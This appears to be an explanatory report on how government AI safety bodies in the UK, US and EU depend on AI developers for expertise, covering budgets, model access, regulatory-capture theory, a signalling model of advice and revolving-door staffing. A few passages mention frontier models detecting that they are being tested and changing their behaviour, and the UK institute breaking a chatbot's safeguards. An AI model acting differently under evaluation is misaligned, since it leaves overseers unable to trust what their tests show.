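# Industry as the Main Source of Technical Expertise for Government AI Safety Bodies

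## The government bodies and the expertise they lack

Government AI safety bodies are state organisations that test, study or supervise advanced AI, chiefly the large general-purpose models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that develop these models employ many of the people who understand them best, control the computers that run them and largely decide who may examine them before release. The government bodies therefore depend on developers for staff, access to models, engineering help and, often, first drafts of the standards and commitments that governments adopt. Defenders of the arrangement say a state has no quicker way to learn about a technology that changes every few months. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which industry influence over policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest.

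The three main government AI safety bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute, a testing center in the US Commerce Department, and the European Union's AI Office. Only the EU office has legal power over developers.

### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute grew out of a meeting that year at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) told Sunak how fast the technology was moving.

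Its researchers test models before and after release. They check whether a model can manipulate people or help with cyberattacks, chemical weapons or biological weapons. They also try to break the safeguards that should stop the model from giving dangerous help. They pass the results to the developer and brief ministers and allied governments.

None of this relies on legal powers. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says the institute "is not a regulator", exchanges information with companies voluntarily, never designates a system as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers held to that position in July 2025, when an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied, in DSIT's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the country's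 existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use.

The institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced the change to "Security" on 14 February 2025 and told MPs that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud. In July 2026 a new government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

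### The US center

The US center has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) still used the name CAISI on 21 July, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name by 12 October.

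Under all three of its names, the center has had much the same job of testing advanced models, mainly for national security risks, and developing standards for them. It too relies on the companies' goodwill. Under Biden, the companies agreed to share details of their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center has no permanent director, and its recent silence and closeness to the White House have raised doubts about its independence.

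### The EU AI Office and the others

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It began with requests for information, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August.

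Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up their own institutes. Several are based on the UK's, a research body that tests models but has no power to impose penalties. Australia opened its centre in 2026, a year after the UK institute's chief technology officer met government leaders there. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

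### Money and staff

The US center receives $10 million a year. ABC News puts that at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which is consistent with the £66 million per financial year listed on the AI Security Institute's website. The often-quoted British figure of £360 million is a total that would last about five and a half years at the present rate of spending. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without specifying how many years it would cover. The public record has better information on staffing than on funding for the EU AI Office, while the reverse is true for the US center.

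The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, probably meaning the technical staff. The AI Office in Brussels has 36 people in the unit that exercises its new powers over advanced models. In an open letter, eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise that number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

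Companies will spend about £500 billion on AI in 2026, according to an estimate by the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. That is more than 7,500 times the UK institute's yearly budget. The ratio is crude, since most of the companies' money goes on chips and data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one. Pay is a fairer comparison because both sides want the same people. Below its senior leaders, the UK institute pays at most £145,000 a year. Many of its staff gave up company packages worth millions of dollars to work there, according to The New York Times. Such packages usually mix salary with shares, so the difference can't be read as an exact multiple, but the institute is clearly asking recruits to accept far less money.

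### Five kinds of expertise

The expertise asymmetry is the gap between what developers know and can do with their models and what a government body can find out alone. A bigger budget would close only part of this gap, so it helps to split "expertise" into five things: skilled people, computing power, the models themselves, facts about how a company trained a model and uses it in-house, and unwritten practical know-how.

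Skilled people are scarce because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so most people who have done it learned the work at one of a handful of companies. A government could ease much of this shortage by matching company pay, and the UK institute has recruited some company researchers for a fraction of it. Governments also have some experts that developers lack. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. The US center chairs a taskforce for such testing, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Its founding members included the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Security Agency. Government specialists may know more than the developer about whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, but they are much less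 likely to know why the model behaves as it does.

Computing power is the one item that anyone with enough money can buy, and developers have it because they spent the money first. The UK institute has priority access to publicly funded machines worth over £1.5 billion, though these are national facilities and not part of its budget. Even so, governments accept help in kind. Britain is setting up a separate laboratory to apply AI to biological threats. HM Treasury has put £100 million into it, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to twice as much, £200 million, in credits that are in effect prepaid use of their models.

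The models are harder to get. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which most leading developers guard as their main commercial asset. Anyone can pay to use a released model, and some companies publish their weights for download. But a body that wants to examine a model before its release needs either the developer's consent or a law. The UK institute has relied on consent, and its access has improved over time. In May 2024 a committee of MPs called it a "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Two years later DSIT (2026) reported access agreements with the major developers and tests of more than 30 models. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model's hacking abilities, the institute was the only government organisation outside the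 United States to receive access for safety testing.

Consent can also depend on a third party. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a debate that June in which a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Anthropic's Fable before release. Another peer answered that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make the two models unavailable to non-US citizens. If that is right, a foreign institute needs the US government's consent as well as the company's, and a larger budget will not secure either.

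### What happens inside the company

Developers' expertise is most exclusive when it concerns training and internal use. Only they know what data went into a model, which methods shaped its behaviour, what went wrong during development and what their staff now use it for. They keep this information private for commercial reasons and, as DSIT noted, because of legal and safety concerns about sharing it.

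Accounts differ on how much the UK AI Security Institute learns about how companies develop their models. The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if developers describe their safety methods to the institute but not how they train their models. Outsiders have no way to check, and the institute keeps much of its research private. Either way, the institute learns only what companies choose to tell it. A government could not buy this information at any likely price, but it could require companies by law to disclose it.

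Even with a legal duty to disclose, officials may not know what to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) looks at systems that a company runs only for its own staff, for instance to write code or speed up research on its next model. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers and competitors test it, and journalists cover it, so regulators hear of problems even if the company doesn't report them. An internal system gets none of this outside scrutiny. Staff may also run it with fewer safeguards than the public version and with permission to change the company's own software. The company can keep retraining it without issuing a new version, so even an accurate list of such systems would soon be out of date.

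Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, and found the same hole in each:

- In the EU, developers must file a detailed report when they put a model on the market. For a system that stays in-house, the main document is a high-level account of the company's safety framework.
- California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, without the test data behind them, and keeps no register of the companies that the law covers.
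- New York does have a register, but it lists the companies and not their internal systems.
- A federal bill would let officials request code, data and weights. They would have to know already which company to investigate.

These rules do require some disclosure. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and California protects employees who raise concerns. But neither state can independently verify what companies file. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose. They contrast it with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

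### Know-how

Practical know-how is the hardest of the five to define. Much of the skill in working with a model (how to prompt it, which tools to give it, when a poor result reflects the test and not the model) comes from using it every day, and the people who do that mostly work for the company that built it. Without this skill, testers can fail to get a model to perform at its best, and they will then tend to report that it is safer than it is. DSIT listed the "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do, among the institute's possible research problems.

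A government can acquire know-how only by hiring the people who have it, and that know-how goes out of date. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said in July 2026 that twelve months in AI equals three generations of frontier models. By that count, a researcher who left a developer a year ago is three generations behind. But public bodies can also build skills of their own. The UK institute's team that simulates attacks recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It may be as good as anyone at breaking safeguards, though that is a narrow skill.

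More disclosure may not make up for missing expertise. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, starts from the premise that oversight depends on an overseer who can evaluate the system. For a simple statistical tool such as COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend, the obstacle is trade secrecy, and publishing the details would remove it. Recent frontier models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this problem. His wider comparison rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, and he presents the patterns he finds as hypotheses. His point about test-aware models does not depend on those ratings, and the UK institute has made the problem a research area.

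Some of the expertise these bodies lack does not exist anywhere yet. The UK institute said in late November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Governments would not get that proof by hiring from the developers, because the developers do not have it.

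## How advice from an interested expert informs or misleads a regulator

A developer that briefs a government body about its own model stands to make more money if the body is lenient. The briefing may still help the body. How much it helps depends on how far the company's interests differ from the public's and on what officials can check for themselves.

### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad rule that officials wrote without any company's help doesn't qualify, nor does a good rule that a company lobbied for. Wei and colleagues think some industry participation is desirable, because it shows regulators how an industry works and gives them technical knowledge. The UK institute and the US center can't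 issue binding rules, so the relevant outcomes are which risks they test for, what they publish and what they tell ministers.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses a stricter definition of capture, under which an industry must have repeatedly and deliberately steered regulation away from the public interest. Anyone alleging capture should define the public interest in terms that evidence could refute, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the shift. Evidence of the industry's motive isn't enough. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to favor the railroads' views more as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that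 the letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, proves only that one interested lawyer expected them to.

Hardly any case meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline business, and even there they call the proof elusive. They accept that they may miss some real capture because they think false diagnoses are the more common error. Government AI safety bodies deal with developers mostly in private, so evidence of intent will seldom surface, and Wei and colleagues' looser definition is more usable for AI. But that definition also makes the accusation of capture easier to make. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, thinks it is already too easy, because people who call an agency captured avoid having to show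 why its policy is bad and can dismiss the policy's defenders as tools of the industry.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter propose a test for this in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. In its simplest version, capture is weak if a regulation's benefits exceed its costs plus the value that industry influence destroys, and strong if they fall short. If a rule would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, industry influence can destroy up to 60 in value before the public would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

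In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to the general law of contracts, injuries and crime. He has other reasons too, such as how little lawmakers can know about a fast-moving technology. But the argument from regulatory capture supports having no AI-specific rules only if the capture would be strong, since weak capture is a reason to repair the rules instead.

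### Rewards, information and culture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Established firms want rules that keep competitors out, and politicians supply the rules in return for votes, money or jobs. Wei and colleagues note that most people who warn of regulatory capture in AI have this model in mind, picturing large developers backing a licence that start-ups can't afford. Philip Morris is a likely example from the tobacco industry. It lobbied in the 2000s for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted to make business harder for new competitors.

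An industry can benefit from a regulator's decision without having captured the regulator. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which spared existing stations new competition, and later writers treated the decision as a classic case of Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs wanted to keep their frequencies. The broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest advocates of expansion. Some incumbents gained from the decision, but nothing suggests that they secured it.

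Companies today want less regulation more often than they want more. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets rules weakened against the public interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared this kind of capture.

Information capture works by shaping what policymakers know, without bribes or threats. A company can choose which facts to pass on, send officials more material than they can read, or set the agenda so that they never ask awkward questions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers technically complex sectors especially prone to it, since regulators there get much of their information from the companies they regulate. But a company that supplies most of the information and often gets its way hasn't necessarily captured the regulator. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture at the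 US Department of Transportation from businesses' heavy involvement in its rulemaking between 2002 and 2005 and their consistent influence on it. Wallach objects, rightly on the evidence he describes, that the same pattern would appear if the businesses had simply won the argument.

In cultural capture, officials come to see the world as the industry does. James Kwak, the legal scholar who developed the idea, names three causes: regulators identify with industry people, defer to their status, or want to stay on good terms with people they meet regularly. According to ProMarket, many US regulators before the 2007–2009 financial crisis believed they were serving the public when they made decisions that turned out badly for it.

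A regulator's closeness to industry can lead observers to overestimate industry's influence on it. Staff at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw US offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, took gifts and even bribes from companies. But voters and elected legislators also wanted more drilling, as Christopher Carrigan found in a study that Moss and Carpenter summarise. To that extent, the agency's eagerness to open the Gulf of Mexico reflected its mandate rather than the oil companies' influence.

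A former policy official writes in ProMarket that Stigler's tradition explains almost everything about regulation but doesn't adequately account for policymakers often not knowing what the right policy is. Government AI safety bodies plainly have this problem.

### A model of advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an uninformed decision-maker can learn from an informed adviser who wants something different. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture introduces the paper's model, usually called the Crawford–Sobel model, with a job interview. If a firm asks applicants whether they are good employees, all of them will say yes, so the firm learns nothing from the answer. If the two sides want exactly the same thing, the answer is fully reliable. The model covers the cases between these extremes.

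Suppose a regulator must decide how permissive to be about a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (keep it off the market) to 1 (allow its release without conditions). The safe level of permissiveness is θ. The developer knows θ, while the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator wants to choose θ, and the developer wants it to choose θ + b, where b is the developer's bias toward permissiveness. Both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level the regulator chooses and the level that side wanted.

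Let b be 0.1. The developer can't credibly report the exact number. If the regulator took reports at face value, a developer with θ = 0.5 would report 0.6. If the regulator then subtracted 0.1, the developer would report 0.7, and so on. A vaguer report can survive, because a lie then has to be a big one. Say the developer may report only "low" or "high", with a cutoff at m. On hearing "low", the regulator picks the middle of the lower range, m/2; on hearing "high", it picks (1 + m)/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must find the two equally good, or developers close to it would switch reports. It wants m + b, so m + b must lie halfway between the two policies:

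m + b = ½ [m/2 + (1 + m)/2], which gives m = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the regulator sets a policy of 0.15 for reports below it and 0.65 for reports above it. A developer with θ = 0.2 wants a policy of 0.3. It tells the truth because the resulting policy of 0.15 is too strict by 0.15, while lying would lead to 0.65, which is too permissive by 0.35 even for the developer. More detailed reports would not be credible, since even three categories would require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. The regulator can therefore learn only whether θ is below or above 0.3.

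If the regulator guesses the middle of a range of length L, its average squared error is L²/12. With no advice, the range is the whole scale, which has length 1, so the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. The two-way report splits the scale into ranges of length 0.3 and 0.7, which reduces the expected loss to 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or 0.031. If the regulator lets the developer decide, the policy is always too permissive by 0.1, so the loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

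If b rises to 0.3, the formula puts the cutoff below zero, so no "low" category exists and no report is credible. Letting the developer decide then produces a loss of 0.3², or 0.090, slightly more than the loss from guessing.

| Regulator's expected loss | Developer's bias 0.1 | Developer's bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decides with no advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Hears the best credible advice | 0.031 | 0.083 (no advice is credible) |
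| Lets the developer decide | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Acts on its own test, typical error 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

### Why a weak regulator delegates

At a bias of 0.1, letting the developer decide cuts the regulator's loss to a third of what it is when the regulator listens and then decides. The loss is always b² + 1/48 with the two-way report and b² with delegation, and finer reports, where they are possible, don't close the gap. In this example, delegation is therefore better whenever the developer's advice is worth anything. An official with no means of testing can delegate for entirely public-spirited reasons, as aviation and banking authorities have done with parts of their work. A regulator that believes every report also delegates in effect, without having decided to.

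Delegating is dangerous because the regulator has to know b, the expert's bias. A regulator that delegates believing the bias is 0.1 expects a loss of 0.010, but if the bias is really 0.3, the loss is 0.090. A body with few experts will have trouble telling which is right. Squared errors also count a policy that is too strict as no worse than one that is too lax by the same amount, yet every error under delegation is on the lax side. If lax errors can kill people and strict ones only delay a product, delegation is worse than it appears in the table.

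In-house measurement is worthwhile when the regulator's own error is smaller than the developer's bias. A test with a typical error of 0.2, taken at face value, gives a loss of 0.040. At a bias of 0.1, that is four times the loss from delegation, so the money spent on testing would be wasted if delegation were acceptable. At a bias of 0.3, the same mediocre test halves the loss from guessing. The regulator's testers don't have to be as good as the developer's, which helps bodies that can't match company pay. But they need to be more accurate when the bias is small, and their budget also counts as a cost.

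### Complexity and overload

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the developer already knows θ. McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, considers the case where someone has to do the research first and only the firm can do it well. He began with the reforms that followed the financial crisis, a compromise that left the basic structure of banking alone and gave regulators more capacity to monitor it. He developed the argument in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), which models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm when the agency can learn only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. In this model, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants as the policy becomes more complex.

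An adversarial agency doesn't solve the problem, because a firm puts less work into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own and it expects the agency to use the results against it. Similarly, an AI developer might avoid testing for a dangerous ability because a positive result could block the release. A legislature may therefore do better with an agency that sympathises with the industry. Moss and Carpenter read McCarty as arguing that a regulator pursuing the public interest can appear to favour industry, and that a policy that favours industry may still be better than a ban or no regulation at all.

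Wallach doubts two of McCarty's assumptions: that enough spending will reveal what a regulation does, and that firms fully understand the harm they cause. Both are doubtful for AI, where even developers can't prove that their safety methods will keep working. A developer's ignorance also weakens the case for delegation. If the developer's own estimate of θ is typically off by 0.3 and it acts on that estimate, delegation at a bias of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.100, which is worse than guessing. Complexity doesn't always favour the firm. Moss and Carpenter give US drug regulation as an exception, where companies must produce trial evidence before they can sell a drug.

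McCarty's regulator has too little information, but Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described one with too much in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Research on AI rulemaking, such as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), still cites her paper. US agencies have to consider outside comments on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Comments can be any length, so companies with large legal and technical staffs can send more material than the agency can digest, all of it accurate. Groups with little money can't keep up and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from industry and has less time to question what it hears.

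Overload and secrecy call for different remedies. A duty to disclose helps when a developer withholds test results, but it could worsen overload in an office of a few dozen people that already has more documents than it can read. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, warns that AI regulators face both dangers, and that thinly staffed ones depend most on the information companies choose to give them. In AI, selective disclosure looks like the bigger worry for now, because the way companies manage information came up in nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews and overload in only one.

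### Expertise that both sides produce

In *Beyond Regulatory Capture* (2018), Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg studied the protection of the North American power grid against cyberattack. They argued that regulators and industry produced the necessary expertise together while writing and applying the rules, rather than regulators borrowing knowledge the industry already had. On this view, both sides learn by working closely together. Wei and colleagues cite the study in support of industry participation.

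The argument fits AI testing quite well. When the UK institute breaks a model's safeguards and tells the developer how, the developer learns something new and the institute gets better at testing. In the formal model's terms, neither side knew θ beforehand. But the bias b remains. The partners can learn a great deal about the questions the developer is happy to ask and very little about others, and officials who enjoy the partnership may not notice. The same programme can involve both joint expertise and information capture, so it matters who chooses the questions.

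### What the model leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser speaks only once. AI developers return with every new model, and officials who catch one misleading them may discount its next report. This threat to a developer's reputation encourages honesty only if false claims are discovered. The truth will come out fairly quickly if a company overstates how well its safeguards block a common request, but a false claim about a rare catastrophe may go undetected for years. Repeated dealings also build the personal ties that cultural capture depends on, so they can make a regulator more lenient even while they make the company more honest.

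Rival experts help a regulator when their biases point in different directions. A competitor has good reason to expose a weak safety claim about another company's model. It has much less reason to tell the regulator that the rules for the whole industry are too loose, because it shares the other companies' bias on that question. Academics could give that warning, provided they don't depend on the same companies for funding or computing power.

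The largest omission from Sobel and Crawford's model is evidence that the regulator can check. Their adviser can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. In those models, a company with an excellent test result will publish it, so officials assume that a silent company has something worse. The company with the next-best result then publishes to avoid that suspicion, and so on until nearly everyone has disclosed. Developers can gain too, since at a bias of 0.1 a developer's own expected loss would fall from 0.041 with the vague two-way report to 0.010 if it could prove θ to the regulator.

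Officials can't treat a company's silence about a test as a sign of a bad result unless they know the company ran the test, because a company that never ran it would also have nothing to report. An official who knows which tests a developer has run, and can rerun some of them, is much better placed to judge its claims than one who receives a well-written summary.

### Signs to look for

Before looking for any sign of capture, someone has to write down what a good policy would be. Otherwise every decision that pleases a company looks suspicious, and every decision that annoys one looks brave. With that done, an outsider could look for these signs in documents and decisions:

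- **Policy moves in both directions.** In the model, credible advice makes the regulator stricter in 30% of cases and more lenient in 70%, and the average policy stays at 0.5. Delegation raises the average to 0.6. A body that learns from companies should sometimes tighten its position after hearing from them. One-way movement is weaker evidence if the body began with rules that were obviously too strict.
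- **The body can check what it hears.** Officials have repeated some of a developer's tests, and have reported it when their results differed. If every figure behind a decision comes from the company, the body is dependent even when the decision is right.
- **Some findings hurt.** Over several years of testing, an independent body should publish results that a developer would have preferred to keep quiet, and some of them should lead to a delay or a change in the model. Confidential fixes may be real, but they give outsiders nothing to go on.
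- **Officials give reasons.** Peru's telecoms and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they received alongside each final decision, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Von Knebel recommends the practice. It shows whether officials weighed an argument or copied it.
- **Critics get the same papers and enough time.** If developers see a draft months before academics and public-interest groups do, the later consultation tells officials little, however many replies they receive.
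- **Refusals become public.** When a developer withholds a model or a document, an informed body can say so and state what it was therefore unable to assess. A captured one is more likely to narrow its question to fit what the company was willing to supply.

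## Staff who come from AI companies and return to them

Most of the company experience inside government AI safety bodies comes from former employees of AI developers who have resigned and now draw a government salary. Secondees, who work in government temporarily while an outside organisation employs or pays them, are much rarer. No minister or journalist has named a secondee at the UK institute or the US center who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another leading developer. The secondees who have caused controversy in Britain worked in the institute's parent department and were employed by an AI consultancy and two research institutes.

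A secondee has a job waiting at the organisation that sent them. A former employee doesn't, but may still own shares in the old company, hold the same views as people there or hope to go back. Staff movement between a government body and the industry it deals with is called the revolving door, and people worry about moves in both directions.

### Former employees on the government payroll

Two of the most senior technical leaders at the UK's AI Security Institute came from AI companies. Jade Leung was head of governance at OpenAI until 2023, when she left to become the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind before joining the institute as a research director in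 April 2024. He later became its chief scientist. The institute mentions its "senior alumni" of both companies when it advertises for staff.

The institute's directors have had other backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until this summer, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and has returned there. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a start-up founder and long-time government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

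In the United States, the best-known recruit was Paul Christiano, who led the technical work on testing. He had run a safety team at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded a nonprofit research group. When he joined the government in April 2024, he gave up a seat on the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

The government pays staff who come from AI companies and can dismiss them, and they owe their old company little beyond confidentiality. Conflict rules deal mainly with money. British civil servants must declare shares whose value their work could affect, and stay out of decisions that would affect that value. US federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests. US ethics rules also generally bar new officials from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency authorises an exception. Someone who comes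 straight from a developer may therefore be unable to work on that developer's models during the year when their knowledge of them is freshest.

Rules of this kind cannot change how a person thinks. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research worth doing needed a developer's models and computing power. After two years in government, he called that "a bad take" and attributed it partly to his "AI lab blinders". He thinks cultural preferences and some groupthink keep companies' safety work within a narrow range. His account is close to what the literature on cultural capture predicts, though he is only one person, and one who noticed the problem and changed his mind.

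Former employees can also be more critical of the industry than those who stay. Irving's *Why I joined AISI* says that market forces constantly push companies to put speed ahead of caution, and that he had felt uneasy doing safety research that also helped to speed up AI. People who leave a company for a lower civil service salary are probably more likely than their former colleagues to have doubts about the industry, but nobody has measured this.

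### Loans and secondments

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, started at the US center on the same day as Christiano. He worked there full time during a sabbatical, from April 2024 to January 2025, and Stanford paid him. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) said that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Congress had never funded the center, which relied on what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget.

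Reich explained that US law allows outside organisations, often universities or foundations, to pay for people who become full-time federal employees. He didn't name the law, but his description fits the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act lets a federal agency arrange an assignment with a university, a state or local government, or certain nonprofits, and the two sides agree on how much of the salary each will pay. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended to four. The person works under federal supervision and is subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. For-profit companies aren't eligible, so a developer couldn't lend the center an engineer this way, but a foundation with money from the AI industry might be able to.

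Britain has no such barrier. DSIT, then the institute's parent department, offered 12-month part-time fellowships for 2025/26 to mid- and late-career experts. Fellows needed links to one of six partner bodies, such as the Royal Society or techUK, the technology industry's trade association. They stayed on their employer's payroll, and DSIT reimbursed the employer up to the equivalent civil service pay. A company whose expert earned more would have to cover the difference or cut the expert's pay. None of the eight AI placements was at the institute.

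According to DSIT's brochure, employers would get back an employee who was "better able to engage with the Civil Service", knew how to feed into policy, and had new contacts in the department. One placement was in the team that champions the technology sector's interests within government, where the fellow might lead its policy work. The employer and that team would want much the same thing, so the fellow would have little trouble serving both. The same arrangement would be much more awkward in a team that tests the employer's products.

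The best-documented British secondments came from organisations close to the AI industry. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported in March 2026 on three organisations that had placed staff in DSIT:

- Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and consultancy, sent a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024. During that year's election campaign it had also lent someone to Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, for one day a week over two months. Labour valued that help at £36,000.
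- The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, paid for its policy adviser Tom Westgarth to spend 11 months in DSIT from November 2024. On LinkedIn he said he had given "strategic steer" on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for using AI to promote growth.
- The Ellison Institute of Technology, founded by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, provided Laura Gilbert, who had previously run the government's own AI development team.

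Gilbert's case shows how hard it can be to tell whom a secondee works for. openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute had hired her from government and sent her straight back to her old job. She told the outlet that the Ellison Institute had seconded her for a short handover to her replacement. OpenUK's profile *Dr Laura Gilbert* lists the Ellison Institute as her employer, with one day a week on secondment to DSIT and another at the Tony Blair Institute. Rules on leaving the civil service are meant to stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues, but they are of little use if a former official is seconded back to work alongside those colleagues.

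Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from the education and housing ministries. Neither came from DSIT, and openDemocracy gave no evidence that the secondments helped Faculty win them. A government spokesperson made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and said the usual ethics rules applied to all secondees. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, said the placements helped technology companies establish themselves at every level of government. The public can't easily judge who is right because the government wouldn't say what Faculty's employee had worked on.

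A complete count is also impossible. When an MP asked about secondees from the consultancy Hakluyt, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the department had had none since July 2024, but that its individual units held the data (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025)). She also reported none from the software company Palantir. Another minister reported no outside secondees in Downing Street over roughly the same period, according to Parallel Parliament's *10 Downing Street* (2025). On the published evidence, the number of secondees from leading developers in either safety body is therefore zero, but no central register exists to confirm this.

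A company can also pay for government staff without sending its own. Meta gave $1 million for a group of AI fellows who build tools for British public services (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*). The five named fellows are four university academics and a scientist from the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research centre. Meta doesn't employ them, so any influence would have to come through gratitude or hopes of more funding.

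### Part-time advisers

Part-time advisers tend to bring the largest conflicts of interest because they keep their other jobs. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the first chair of what is now the UK institute in June 2023. The job took ten days a year, and he remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He owned shares in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera, which all fell directly within the institute's remit.

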